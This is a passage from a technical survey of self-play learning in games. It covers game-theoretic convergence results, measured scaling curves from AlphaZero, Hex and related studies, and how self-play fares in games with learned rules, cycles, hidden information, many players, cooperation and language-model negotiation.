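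Even a perfect improvement step only makes a player better against the opponent used in the calculation. In self-play that opponent keeps changing, and a program can beat an earlier copy of itself without getting any closer to optimal play. This part of the problem falls under game theory.

### Theorems about two-player zero-sum games

Rock-paper-scissors has no best move, but it does have a best strategy. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many options and may randomise among them. If A is the table of payoffs, and p and q are the two players' probabilities for their options, then

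max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq

The left side is the most one player can secure against an opponent who knows p and plays the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player. Since the two are equal, the game has a definite value, and each player has a strategy that secures it. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This applies to chess if we treat a complete plan for every possible position as a single option. Optimal play in chess doesn't need randomness, because nothing is hidden.

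The minimax theorem guarantees that optimal play exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Fictitious play comes closer to self-play. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's whole record so far. The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recount that Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way for a computer to solve games. In 1951, Julia Robinson proved that it works for every finite two-player zero-sum game.

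Rock-paper-scissors shows most clearly what it means for fictitious play to "work". If both players open with rock, paper is the best reply, so both switch to paper. Once the record contains enough paper, both switch to scissors, and later back to rock. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a version in which each run of the same move is one round longer than the last. The players never settle on one move, but each run makes up a smaller and smaller part of the record, so the overall shares of rock, paper and scissors, which are the averages Robinson's theorem is about, approach one third each.

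The zero-sum condition is essential. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

Robinson's proof also did not establish how fast the averages converge. A natural measure is the gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strongest form of this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example relied on unfavorable choices between equally good replies. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten options per player in which the gap shrinks only as fast as 1/∛t, however such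 ties are broken.

Abernethy and colleagues have now shown that there is no limit to how slow convergence can get. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game in which the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), and they have checked the construction in Lean. In the game with 20 options per player, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and in the game with 76 options it takes 100 million times as many. Robinson's guarantee still holds in all these games, but it would be of little practical use when convergence is this slow.

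Chess is a sequence of decisions, and a learner does not begin with the table of payoffs in hand. The closest theorems are about Markov games, in which two players move through a series of positions, sometimes with an element of chance. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, designed a program that learns such a game entirely by playing itself. If the game has S positions, at most H steps, and A and B options for the two players, their program comes within ε of equilibrium after roughly

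H⁶ × S × (A + B) / ε²

games. They also cite a proof that no method can manage with fewer than about H³ × S × (A + B) / ε² in the worst case. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives a method that first builds a model of the game. It needs about H³ × S × A × B / ε² games, which is better for long games and worse for games with many options.

These theorems don't apply to AlphaZero. They require a two-player, zero-sum game with a fixed maximum length, and a program that keeps a separate table entry for each position. Tic-tac-toe meets these conditions, but chess has far too many positions for any table. AlphaZero relies on its network to generalize from positions it has seen to positions it hasn't, and none of the theorems covers such generalization.

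Bai and colleagues also proved that learning the best reply to a fixed, unknown opponent can be harder than learning optimal play. In the worst case, it is as hard as learning parity with noise, which computer scientists believe to be infeasible. This counts in favour of self-play, because it means that learning against a fixed opponent is not always easier for a program than learning against a copy of itself.

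All of these theorems describe self-play approaching a ceiling, and none of them implies accelerating improvement. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures success by the gap between a pair of strategies and optimal play, which cannot fall below zero. Once the gap reaches zero, more practice cannot make the strategies any safer against a perfect opponent. Progress also slows along the way, because the number of games needed to reduce the gap to ε grows as 1/ε². Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many games, and the lower bound shows that this slowdown is not specific to one algorithm.

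### Transitive and cyclic strength

Fictitious play uses the whole record of past play, while AlphaZero trained only against its latest version. Whether a program improves by training this way depends on whether strength in the game is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player also beats everyone the second player beats. A single rating such as Elo predicts how often each player wins from the difference between their ratings, so it can represent only transitive strength. In rock-paper-scissors, strength is cyclic. A program that learned to beat its latest copy would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting better.

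In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) asked how the two kinds of strength combine in games people actually play. They suggest picturing the possible strategies as a spinning top, with height representing transitive strength and width representing the number of strategies at about the same level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to nearly everything. It is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows again towards optimal play, where differences in style matter less and less.

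Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their proof, two players use their early moves as a code, each placing stones on one half of the board in a pattern that represents a number. Once both numbers are on the board, the players look them up in a prearranged table to see who should win, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can assign wins in any pattern, including a cycle. The same argument produces a cycle of 47 strategies for tic-tac-toe.

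Nobody would play Go like this, so we can learn little from the proof about the cycles that a learning program is likely to meet. To study the overall shape, Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they assembled about 1,000 players each from search programs with different settings, including some that tried to lose, and recorded how each player did against the others. They found the spinning top in all nine games, but not in Blotto, a game from the theoretical literature in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. In Blotto, the number of strategies that a player has to mix keeps growing with skill.

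The sampling weakens this evidence somewhat. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, too many to test them all, and search programs that look different distances ahead are bound to vary in strength. The contrast with Blotto is reassuring, but any claim about the shape of a game as large as Go remains a hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains when a program needs a population of opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the population contains every style in a cluster at one level, any newcomer that beats all its members must belong to a higher level. If the population lacks some of those styles, a newcomer that beats every member may still be at the same level, because styles at one level can beat each other in a cycle.

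They tested this with a simple procedure that started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the population's oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest such player. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Nearly all populations above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the best available strategy. A population of one, which is ordinary self-play, was enough in an artificial game with purely transitive strength, but no size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

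Because the top narrows as skill increases, a stronger program needs fewer opponents. Tree search lifts even a poorly trained network above the wide middle, which may be why AlphaZero needed only one opponent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained in a league that included agents trained to find and exploit weaknesses in the others. The theory offers no practical way to calculate in advance how many opponents a program needs, because that would require going through the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

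### How a loop with no outside data can learn

The source of AlphaZero's knowledge is still a puzzle. In Claude Shannon's theory, the information in a source is its entropy H, the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome. No calculation can increase it, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for any function f. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training program is also short. Yet the finished network has tens of millions of parameters, which encode openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces.

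*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules by checking every continuation, and would learn nothing from AlphaZero. In the same sense, a completed sudoku contains no information beyond its clues, but people learn something by solving one because they cannot see the answer immediately.

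Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited time, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Consider every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to some data X. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits it takes to specify the data with the help of the program's predictions. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, which is the structure that this observer can extract. The other term is whatever still looks random. Unlike Shannon's entropy, both quantities depend on T, and computation can increase them.

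An experiment with cellular automata shows the difference. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and its two neighbours'. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps ahead. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the outcome from random noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation and extracted far more structure than under either of the other rules. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation creates learnable information in some processes and almost none in others.

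Finzi and colleagues' account of epiplexity fits AlphaZero well, though they did not measure it for AlphaZero. The network has to judge a position in a single pass, without examining thousands of continuations. Training condenses the results of earlier searches into patterns the network can apply immediately. The information in its parameters comes from calculations the program has already done, which explains how AlphaZero could need so little data and so much hardware.

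This solves the puzzle, but the ceiling remains. With unlimited computation, a short program could play perfect chess by checking every line of play, which would leave almost no structure to extract. Something similar happened in a further experiment with rule 54, where epiplexity at first rose with computing power, then dropped abruptly once the models had enough to simulate the automaton step by step. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data. They also stress that a model can extract plenty of structure that is useless for other tasks, so high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer.

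Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply the same idea to language models that set their own problems. Like Chen and Li, they note that this is not a zero-sum game, and they add that it has no Nash equilibrium to aim for. Progress depends instead on whether each round still produces something the model can learn. In three kinds of coding task, they found that the amount the model could learn varied substantially from round to round.

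### The features that the theory relies on

The results for closed games depend on six features:

- Exact rules that a computer can simulate cheaply. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find out where each move leads, and in its matches the program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second.
- A result for every game. Without one, the network's values have nothing to match. DeepMind had to enforce this in chess and shogi by stopping very long games and scoring them as draws.
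- An opponent whose strength always matches. A beginner who only ever played a champion would lose whatever they tried, and the results would give little indication of which moves were better.
- Zero-sum payoffs. The minimax theorem and Robinson's theorem both require them, and Shapley's example shows that fictitious play can fail without them.
- Mostly transitive strength. Otherwise, a program can beat its latest copy forever without improving.
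- A finite game. This ensures that optimal play exists and that a series of exact improvements must come to an end.

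## Measured learning curves in games: how gains shrink and where they stop

The theorems about two-player zero-sum games predict that progress slows as play approaches the optimum. Training runs show how quickly it slows in practice, and whether real programs ever get there. Most of the measurements use Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

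1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. A 400-point lead raises this to 91%, or odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In the shorter of DeepMind's two training runs, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper about an Othello program built on the same method, cites this figure to show how much practice the method needs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper, reports that the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using a twelfth of the hardware.

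The longer run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. The program passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, within three days. On day 21 it matched AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, which had beaten the world's top player, and it finished at 5,185. The 18 days before it matched Master added at most about 1,100 points, or about 60 a day, and the last 19 days added about 330, or 17 a day. The late gains were still real, since the finished program beat Master by 89 games to 11.

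The learning curve measured in *AlphaGo Zero* became less steep after the first few days, even though each gain in strength also improved the practice games, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) stress.

AlphaZero's runs were shorter, and Silver and colleagues give the point in each at which it overtook an established program.

| Game | Training time | Practice games | Point of overtaking | Final match of 100 games |
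|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 43% of the way through (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 16% (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 24% (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

In shogi, AlphaZero went from random moves to the level of a champion program in the first sixth of its training. Over the remaining five sixths, it built a lead of roughly 400 rating points over that program, as measured in their final match.

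AlphaZero's learning curve in Go flattened below the game's ceiling. The program finished at an estimated 4,430 Elo, far below the 5,185 that AlphaGo Zero had already reached. Training settings and the rating scale can also flatten a curve. DeepMind cut the size of the network's adjustments tenfold at three points in each run, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the Elo scale. Telling whether a program has stalled or has reached the game's ceiling requires a game for which optimal play is already known.

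### Hex, where the ceiling is known

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured learning curves in Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so every other rating measures the distance below perfect play.

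Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, rated them by having them play about 700 million games against one another, and played the best against MoHex. Training all the models took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

Every run traced an S-shape, with play that was no better than random at first, then a steady climb, then a plateau. The best models reached their plateau at zero, where they split their games evenly with MoHex. Jones took the best rating achieved with each amount of computation and fitted a line to the climbing part:

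Elo = 510 × log₁₀(F) − 430 × n − 4,400, capped at 0

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and n is the width of the board. For a 9×9 board the formula becomes 510 × log₁₀(F) − 8,270. This reaches zero when log₁₀(F) is 16.2, so perfect play requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

| Training operations, 9×9 board | Rating from the fitted line | Expected score against perfect play |
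|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | −1,130 | 0.15% |
| 10¹⁵ | −620 | 3% |
| 10¹⁶ | −110 | 35% |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0 | 50% |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 (the line alone would give +400) | 50% |

The last row shows the ceiling. Jones allowed runs on the 9×9 board to use up to 10¹⁷ operations, six times what perfect play requires, but the extra computation brought no improvement because no player can do better than break even against a perfect opponent when each side moves first equally often. Below the ceiling, further progress takes more and more computation. Going from −1,130 to −620 takes 9 × 10¹⁴ more operations, and the next 510 points take ten times as many.

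Strength never jumped at any point, though Jones had wondered whether it would. A jump might have meant that a model had hit on a key insight. The curves were so regular that a fit to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the prediction improved rapidly with each board size added. Strength also followed an S-shaped curve as models were given more time to search during a game. With ten times more training, a model could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

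Elo assumes that strength is transitive, which may not hold, so Jones rated every model again using only games against a single strong opponent. The curves kept their shape, but the constants changed. The refitted line is Elo = 600 × log₁₀(F) − 590 × n − 4,700, which puts perfect play on 9×9 at about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, three times the original figure.

### Connect Four, Pentago and the choice of unit

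Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained networks of many sizes, six times each, and compared them with a perfect Connect Four program and a nearly perfect Pentago one. In both games, the best rating again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation until it reached the ceiling. It rose about 220 points per tenfold increase in computation, less than half of Jones's slope. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they suggest it may be because the games differ or because Jones's networks grew in depth as well as width.

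A simple lottery provides a baseline for these slopes. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computation then wins two thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that independent sampling of this kind gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in computation. AlphaZero gained somewhat more than that at Hex and much less at Connect Four and Pentago. Straight lines fit the gains in all three games, whereas one would expect the slopes to steepen if practice had made the programs better at learning.

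Whether gains shrink depends partly on the unit. Each extra operation adds less Elo than the one before. But a tenfold increase in computation at Hex multiplies the odds of beating a fixed, weaker opponent by about 19, so the odds grow faster than the computation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same progress can look bounded as a win rate and unbounded as playing strength. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine adds nothing for anyone who only wants to beat humans. But gains in Hex stop at perfect play whatever the unit, because no better moves exist.

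Neumann and Gros also suggest that DeepMind's curves went flat because its networks were too small. In the games they tested, the best network size grew roughly as computation to the power 0.6, and training used computation most efficiently when it stopped long before the curve went flat. If the same rule held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small for the computation used to train them. This is a long extrapolation from small games and a different type of network, but it fits the evidence from Go, where AlphaZero stopped well short of a strength that another program had reached.

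*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds the same straight-line relationship between Elo and the logarithm of training computation on single-player tasks, where it rates agents by simulating matches between them.

### Chess for $43

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program from random play in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. The program played 3.25 million practice games and reached a rating of 3,251 against versions of Stockfish with limited search.

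That rating depends on 100,000 searches per move. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the one after that added 137, so the gains here shrank even on a logarithmic scale. Some of the decline may come from draws, and some from Braun running more searches in parallel at the larger settings, which makes each search less useful.

Braun compared five training campaigns. The large improvements came between campaigns, when Braun changed the network, the way the program generated games and the efficiency of the code. In terms of the three kinds of loop, the program ran a fixed method and a person improved it.

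One of Braun's failures shows how self-play can compound its own errors. To save computation, an earlier version left the late stages of long games out of the main training data. The program became bad at finishing games it was winning, so more games reached the length limit, up to 32% of them. It then scored those games with its own unreliable estimates, which made it worse at finishing later games. Braun had to restore the missing endgames and score unfinished games with a full search.

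### When larger networks played worse

More computation sometimes brings no gain. Neumann and Gros found in 2022 that their largest networks for Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, were clearly weaker than medium-sized ones. A larger network can represent every strategy a smaller one can, so the problem must have been in the training.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same decline in checkers. They ruled out the ceiling as the cause because Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. They then counted how often each position came up in play. The counts roughly followed Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Later positions are usually much rarer than opening positions because the possibilities multiply with each move.

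Networks generally learned the common positions best. This works well in Connect Four and Pentago, because the common positions are openings, where good judgement matters most. In Oware and checkers, however, captures empty the board, so many games pass through the same few endings. For example, there are only 992 ways to place one king for each side on a checkers board.

In Oware, larger networks judged endings better than smaller ones did, but openings worse. The largest network's error on early positions fell at first, then rose as training went on. Neumann and Gros suspect the network was forgetting what it had learned about them. The likely result from an opening position changes as the players improve, so the network has to keep relearning it, whereas the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. The improvement on endings doesn't make up for the loss on openings, because a search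 can solve most endings without the network's help.

Their explanation remains a hypothesis, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. In the earlier study, Neumann and Gros fixed a similar failure in a toy game by bringing back AlphaGo Zero's test match between new and old networks.

### Can a ceiling be too distant to matter?

Someone who sees self-play as a model of unlimited growth could accept all of these results but object that 9×9 Hex is too small to be representative, and that on a large enough board no program would ever come near perfect play. Fogelson and colleagues suggest something similar about chess, where engines may be able to keep improving as computation grows by many orders of magnitude.

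Extending Jones's line to larger boards can test this reply. Each step in board width multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about 7. Ten steps take the board from 9×9 to 19×19, the size of a Go board, and raise the compute to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is some 15 times the estimated 3 × 10²³ used for AlphaGo Zero, a large but feasible amount. A 30×30 board would need 8 × 10³³, about two billion times as much as 19×19. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the boards used to fit the line, and the refitted version gives 3 × 10²⁶ for 19×19. MoHex can't be used to check them because it plays perfectly only up to 9×9.

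Even so, the reply is right that a modest increase in board size would put the ceiling beyond any foreseeable budget. But the slope would remain, and it alone is enough to make yearly gains shrink. Suppose a program trains on a huge board with the same hardware every year, and already plays better than random by the end of the first year. Its total computation doubles in the second year, which adds 154 points. The tenth year adds 23. To gain a steady 510 points a year, the program would need to multiply its total computation by ten each year, and winning at Hex does not provide the extra computation.

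The same arithmetic applies to a learner that moves to a larger board whenever it masters the current one. If each step in width takes seven times as much computation as the last, ten times as much computation adds only about 1.2 steps. The learner would never run out of boards, but its computation would have to grow exponentially for board width to grow at a constant rate.

This assumes that mastering one board size doesn't reduce the compute needed to master the next. Jones trained separate models for each size, so the curves can't show whether a learner that carried its knowledge from one size to the next would need a multiple smaller than seven, or whether that multiple would keep falling.

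## Games that lack one of these features: what self-play did there

Go, chess and Hex have every feature that the theory relies on. Games that lack some of these features can show which ones a self-play program doesn't need. Most comparisons are rough because two games usually differ in several ways at once. In Diplomacy and in a negotiation game, however, researchers changed only the number of players or the payoffs.

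### Rules the program has to learn

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, which moves are legal there, and whether the game has ended. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, searches over lists of numbers instead of boards, using three learned functions. The first turns the current position into a list. The second takes a list and a possible move, and returns a new list that stands in for the next position. The third takes a list and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

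Training does not require a list to describe the board. It feeds five moves from a real game, one after another, through the second function and adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the search's choices and the game's result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with less computation per position. The learned model also remained reliable in Go searches of ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than those in training.

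MuZero still needed the real game. In its practice games, a simulator that knew the rules carried out each move, listed the legal moves in the current position and determined the winner. MuZero therefore shows that a program can search without knowing the rules, but it doesn't show that learning is possible without play. Where real trials are slow or expensive, a learned model can reduce the work of planning, but someone still has to run the trials.

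A learned model can also be worse than the real rules. When Schrittwieser and colleagues applied MuZero to 57 Atari video games, longer searches stopped helping at about 100 simulations. They suspect that the model was less accurate there than in Go. (The Atari games have one player, so these results are about planning and not about self-play.)

### Strength that runs in cycles

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players command armies in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating human games. It then trained in a league of varied opponents, in line with the spinning-top theory.

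Noam Brown, whose program Libratus beat professional poker players, said in The Transcript Desk's interview *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* that leaving out human data, as AlphaZero had, "didn't work out very well" in StarCraft. The interviewer suggested that the cause was the action space, the range of things a player can do at any moment, and Brown agreed. Random moves in Go still finish a game with a winner, and some of them are good by accident. In StarCraft, random orders to dozens of units almost never amount to a plan, so a program that starts without human data has few successes to learn from.

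Brown thinks a big enough network could manage without human data if it trained long enough, but considers this impractical. His point is about how hard it is to find good play, not whether optimal play exists. StarCraft also hides most of the map from each player, so we can't tell from AlphaStar how much of the need for a league came from cycles alone.

Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, is a better test because both players can see the whole position. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 10,000 human games and found cycles mainly among mid-rated players, as the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. Saved versions of a program that learned by self-play also beat one another in cycles.

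Li and colleagues then built JiangJun, which combines AlphaZero-style search with a population of players. It repeatedly computes a mixture of the current members that would be a Nash equilibrium if they were the only strategies in the game, then trains a new member to beat that mixture. To measure how exploitable programs remained, they trained opponents to exploit each one. Such an opponent won 25.53% of its games against a standard AlphaZero program for Xiangqi, but only 8.41% against JiangJun. JiangJun also won more than 85% of its games against the standard program.

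The population helped, but ordinary self-play still produced a competent player despite the cycles. The exploiting opponents give only a lower limit on each program's weakness, since a better exploiter might have won more often. Many designers choose something between AlphaZero's single opponent and a full population. Li and colleagues list OpenAI's Dota 2 program among those that played against their latest version in most games and against a randomly chosen older version in about a fifth.

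### Hidden information

Poker needed different algorithms because a hand has no fixed value for a search to find. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even when a third of such bets are bluffs. The opponent should fold if the player bluffs less often than that and call if the player bluffs more often. Whether a bluff with a particular weak hand makes money therefore depends on what the player does with all the other hands it might hold.

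AlphaZero's search considers one position at a time and can't account for hidden information, such as an opponent's cards in poker. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero doesn't directly handle such games either. The standard method in poker, counterfactual regret minimisation, goes back over each decision and adds up how much better every alternative would have done. It then chooses the alternatives with larger totals more often. This method doesn't use AlphaZero's search, but it still learns through self-play. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies it tries approaches an equilibrium.

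### More than two players

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They all move at once, and nobody can win without help from others. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can't exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games. In a two-player version, DORA became superhuman. In the full game, it reached an equilibrium very different from human play. A single program trained on human games lost badly at a table full of DORA players, but a single DORA player did no better than average at a table full of programs trained on human games. The better style therefore depended on who else was playing.

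In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy from any equilibrium secures the value of the game against every opponent. With seven players, this guarantee is lost even if the scores always add up to the same total, because two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Self-play can then settle on one of many equilibria, and skill at that one guarantees nothing among players who have settled on another. Similarly, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who has perfected one is in trouble in a country that uses the other.

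Extra players don't always cause this problem. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* notes that self-play was enough for superhuman play in six-player poker. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives a condition that separates games where self-play works from games where it doesn't. Roughly, a strategy learned by self-play still does well against opponents it didn't train with if the game is close to a set of separate two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and if equilibrium play in the whole game is close to equilibrium play in each contest.

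In Diplomacy, researchers solved much of the problem by using human data again. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes methods that penalise a program for straying from a model of human play. Programs that used this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. The two-player result shows that self-play could cope with the game's huge number of possible moves. In the full game, the program also learned from human data which of many possible conventions the other players would follow.

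### Pure cooperation

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they have to rely on a limited number of hints, each about the colour or number of a partner's cards.

Copies of a single program can give these hints private meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint about blue cards that means "play your leftmost card". Two copies that share this convention score well together, but a stranger who takes the hint literally will look for a blue card.

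*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a leading self-play program averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with partners that differed only in the random seed used in training. The game and the method were the same, so the three-point drop came entirely from clashing conventions.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* describes a smaller experiment that isolates the clash. It consisted of 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi, where a player who sees the hidden hand has two possible signals. Either signal can stand for either hand, as long as the players agree on the code. Different runs settled on different codes, and players from runs with opposite codes failed to coordinate.

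Other-Play is meant to prevent arbitrary codes by shuffling interchangeable labels, such as colours, between partners during training. A hint about blue can't reliably mean "leftmost" if the partner may see blue as red. In the 2020 experiments, a program trained this way did better with people than the leading self-play program did. But shuffling removes only some conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 with copies of itself and 17.36 with independently trained partners.

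In its basic form, Off-Belief Learning goes further and stops the program from relying on conventions at all. This version scored only 20.52 with copies of itself, but it still scored 20.41 with independently trained partners. With programs that imitate human players, it scored 13.10, slightly higher than Other-Play's 12.18. Judging only by scores between copies would have meant picking the wrong program for working with unfamiliar partners. *The Convention Gap* (2026) still lists this mismatch as a recurring problem in Hanabi and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

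### One negotiation game with three sets of payoffs

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested language models on one game with three sets of payoffs. Their results were almost the reverse of the rule that Diplomacy and Hanabi suggest, which is that self-play works when payoffs are opposed and fails to generalise when they aren't.

Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to them but not to the other player. After exchanging messages, each privately submits the list of items they expect to receive. If the two lists together account for every item, the deal goes through, and otherwise both players get nothing. If X is the value of one player's items to that player and Y is the value of the other's items to the other, the first player's reward is

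R = X + λY

With λ = 0, each player is scored only on their own items. Liao and colleagues call this version semi-competitive, since the players benefit from different divisions but both lose if they can't agree. With λ = 1, the players share a joint score, and with λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

Liao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. In each of ten rounds, two copies played 500 games, and the model then trained on the dialogues that scored above average. In the first two versions, 60 paid workers also played against models from different stages of training.

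| Version | With a copy, before → after | With people, before → best |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Zero-sum (λ = −1) | always averages 0 | no agreement in about 95% of preliminary games |

The highest possible average scores between copies are 7.5 in the semi-competitive version and 15 in the cooperative one, so the trained models got most of the way to the maximum. More surprisingly, their gains carried over to games with people.

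In the zero-sum version, the model learned to submit the list of items that the *other* player should receive, a mistake that goes unnoticed only when both players make it. Suppose two copies agree to split three books, two for the first player and one for the second. If both copies make this mistake, the first asks for one book and the second for two. The lists still add up to three, so the deal goes through. If a person who follows the rules were the second player, they would ask for one book, and the lists would add up to only two, so the deal would fail. The model reached more and more agreements with itself, but it did not improve against GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model that Liao and colleagues used as an outside opponent.

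This doesn't contradict the theorems about zero-sum games, which apply to procedures that approach an equilibrium. Liao and colleagues' procedure only copied successful dialogues, and the zero-sum version produced very few of them, because a player does better to refuse any deal that would leave it behind. They therefore had to add zero-scoring agreements to the training data. With so few good examples, a bad habit could easily come to dominate the model's play.

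In the other two versions, self-play raised scores by teaching the model to follow the rules and finish the game, not to bargain better. Before training, only 6.8% of games between copies of the model ended in agreement, because it invented items, contradicted itself and submitted invalid lists. After training, 96.4% did in the semi-competitive version and 91.0% in the cooperative one. In semi-competitive games with people, scores rose with training overall, but not among the games that ended in agreement (the correlation there was −0.04).

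Scores also levelled off or fell after only about ten rounds, and cooperative scores with people began to fall sooner. In another test, Liao and colleagues first trained the model on games that GPT-4 had played. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score with people from 4.2 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive version, and a third round cut it to 3.6.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the model may have avoided the private codes seen in Hanabi because ten rounds were too few for such codes to develop, or because a model trained on text by many different people already behaves a little like a population. Both explanations are guesses, but the second fits what happened in Diplomacy, where human data also kept programs close to conventions that people share.

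### KataGo and the difference between strength and optimal play

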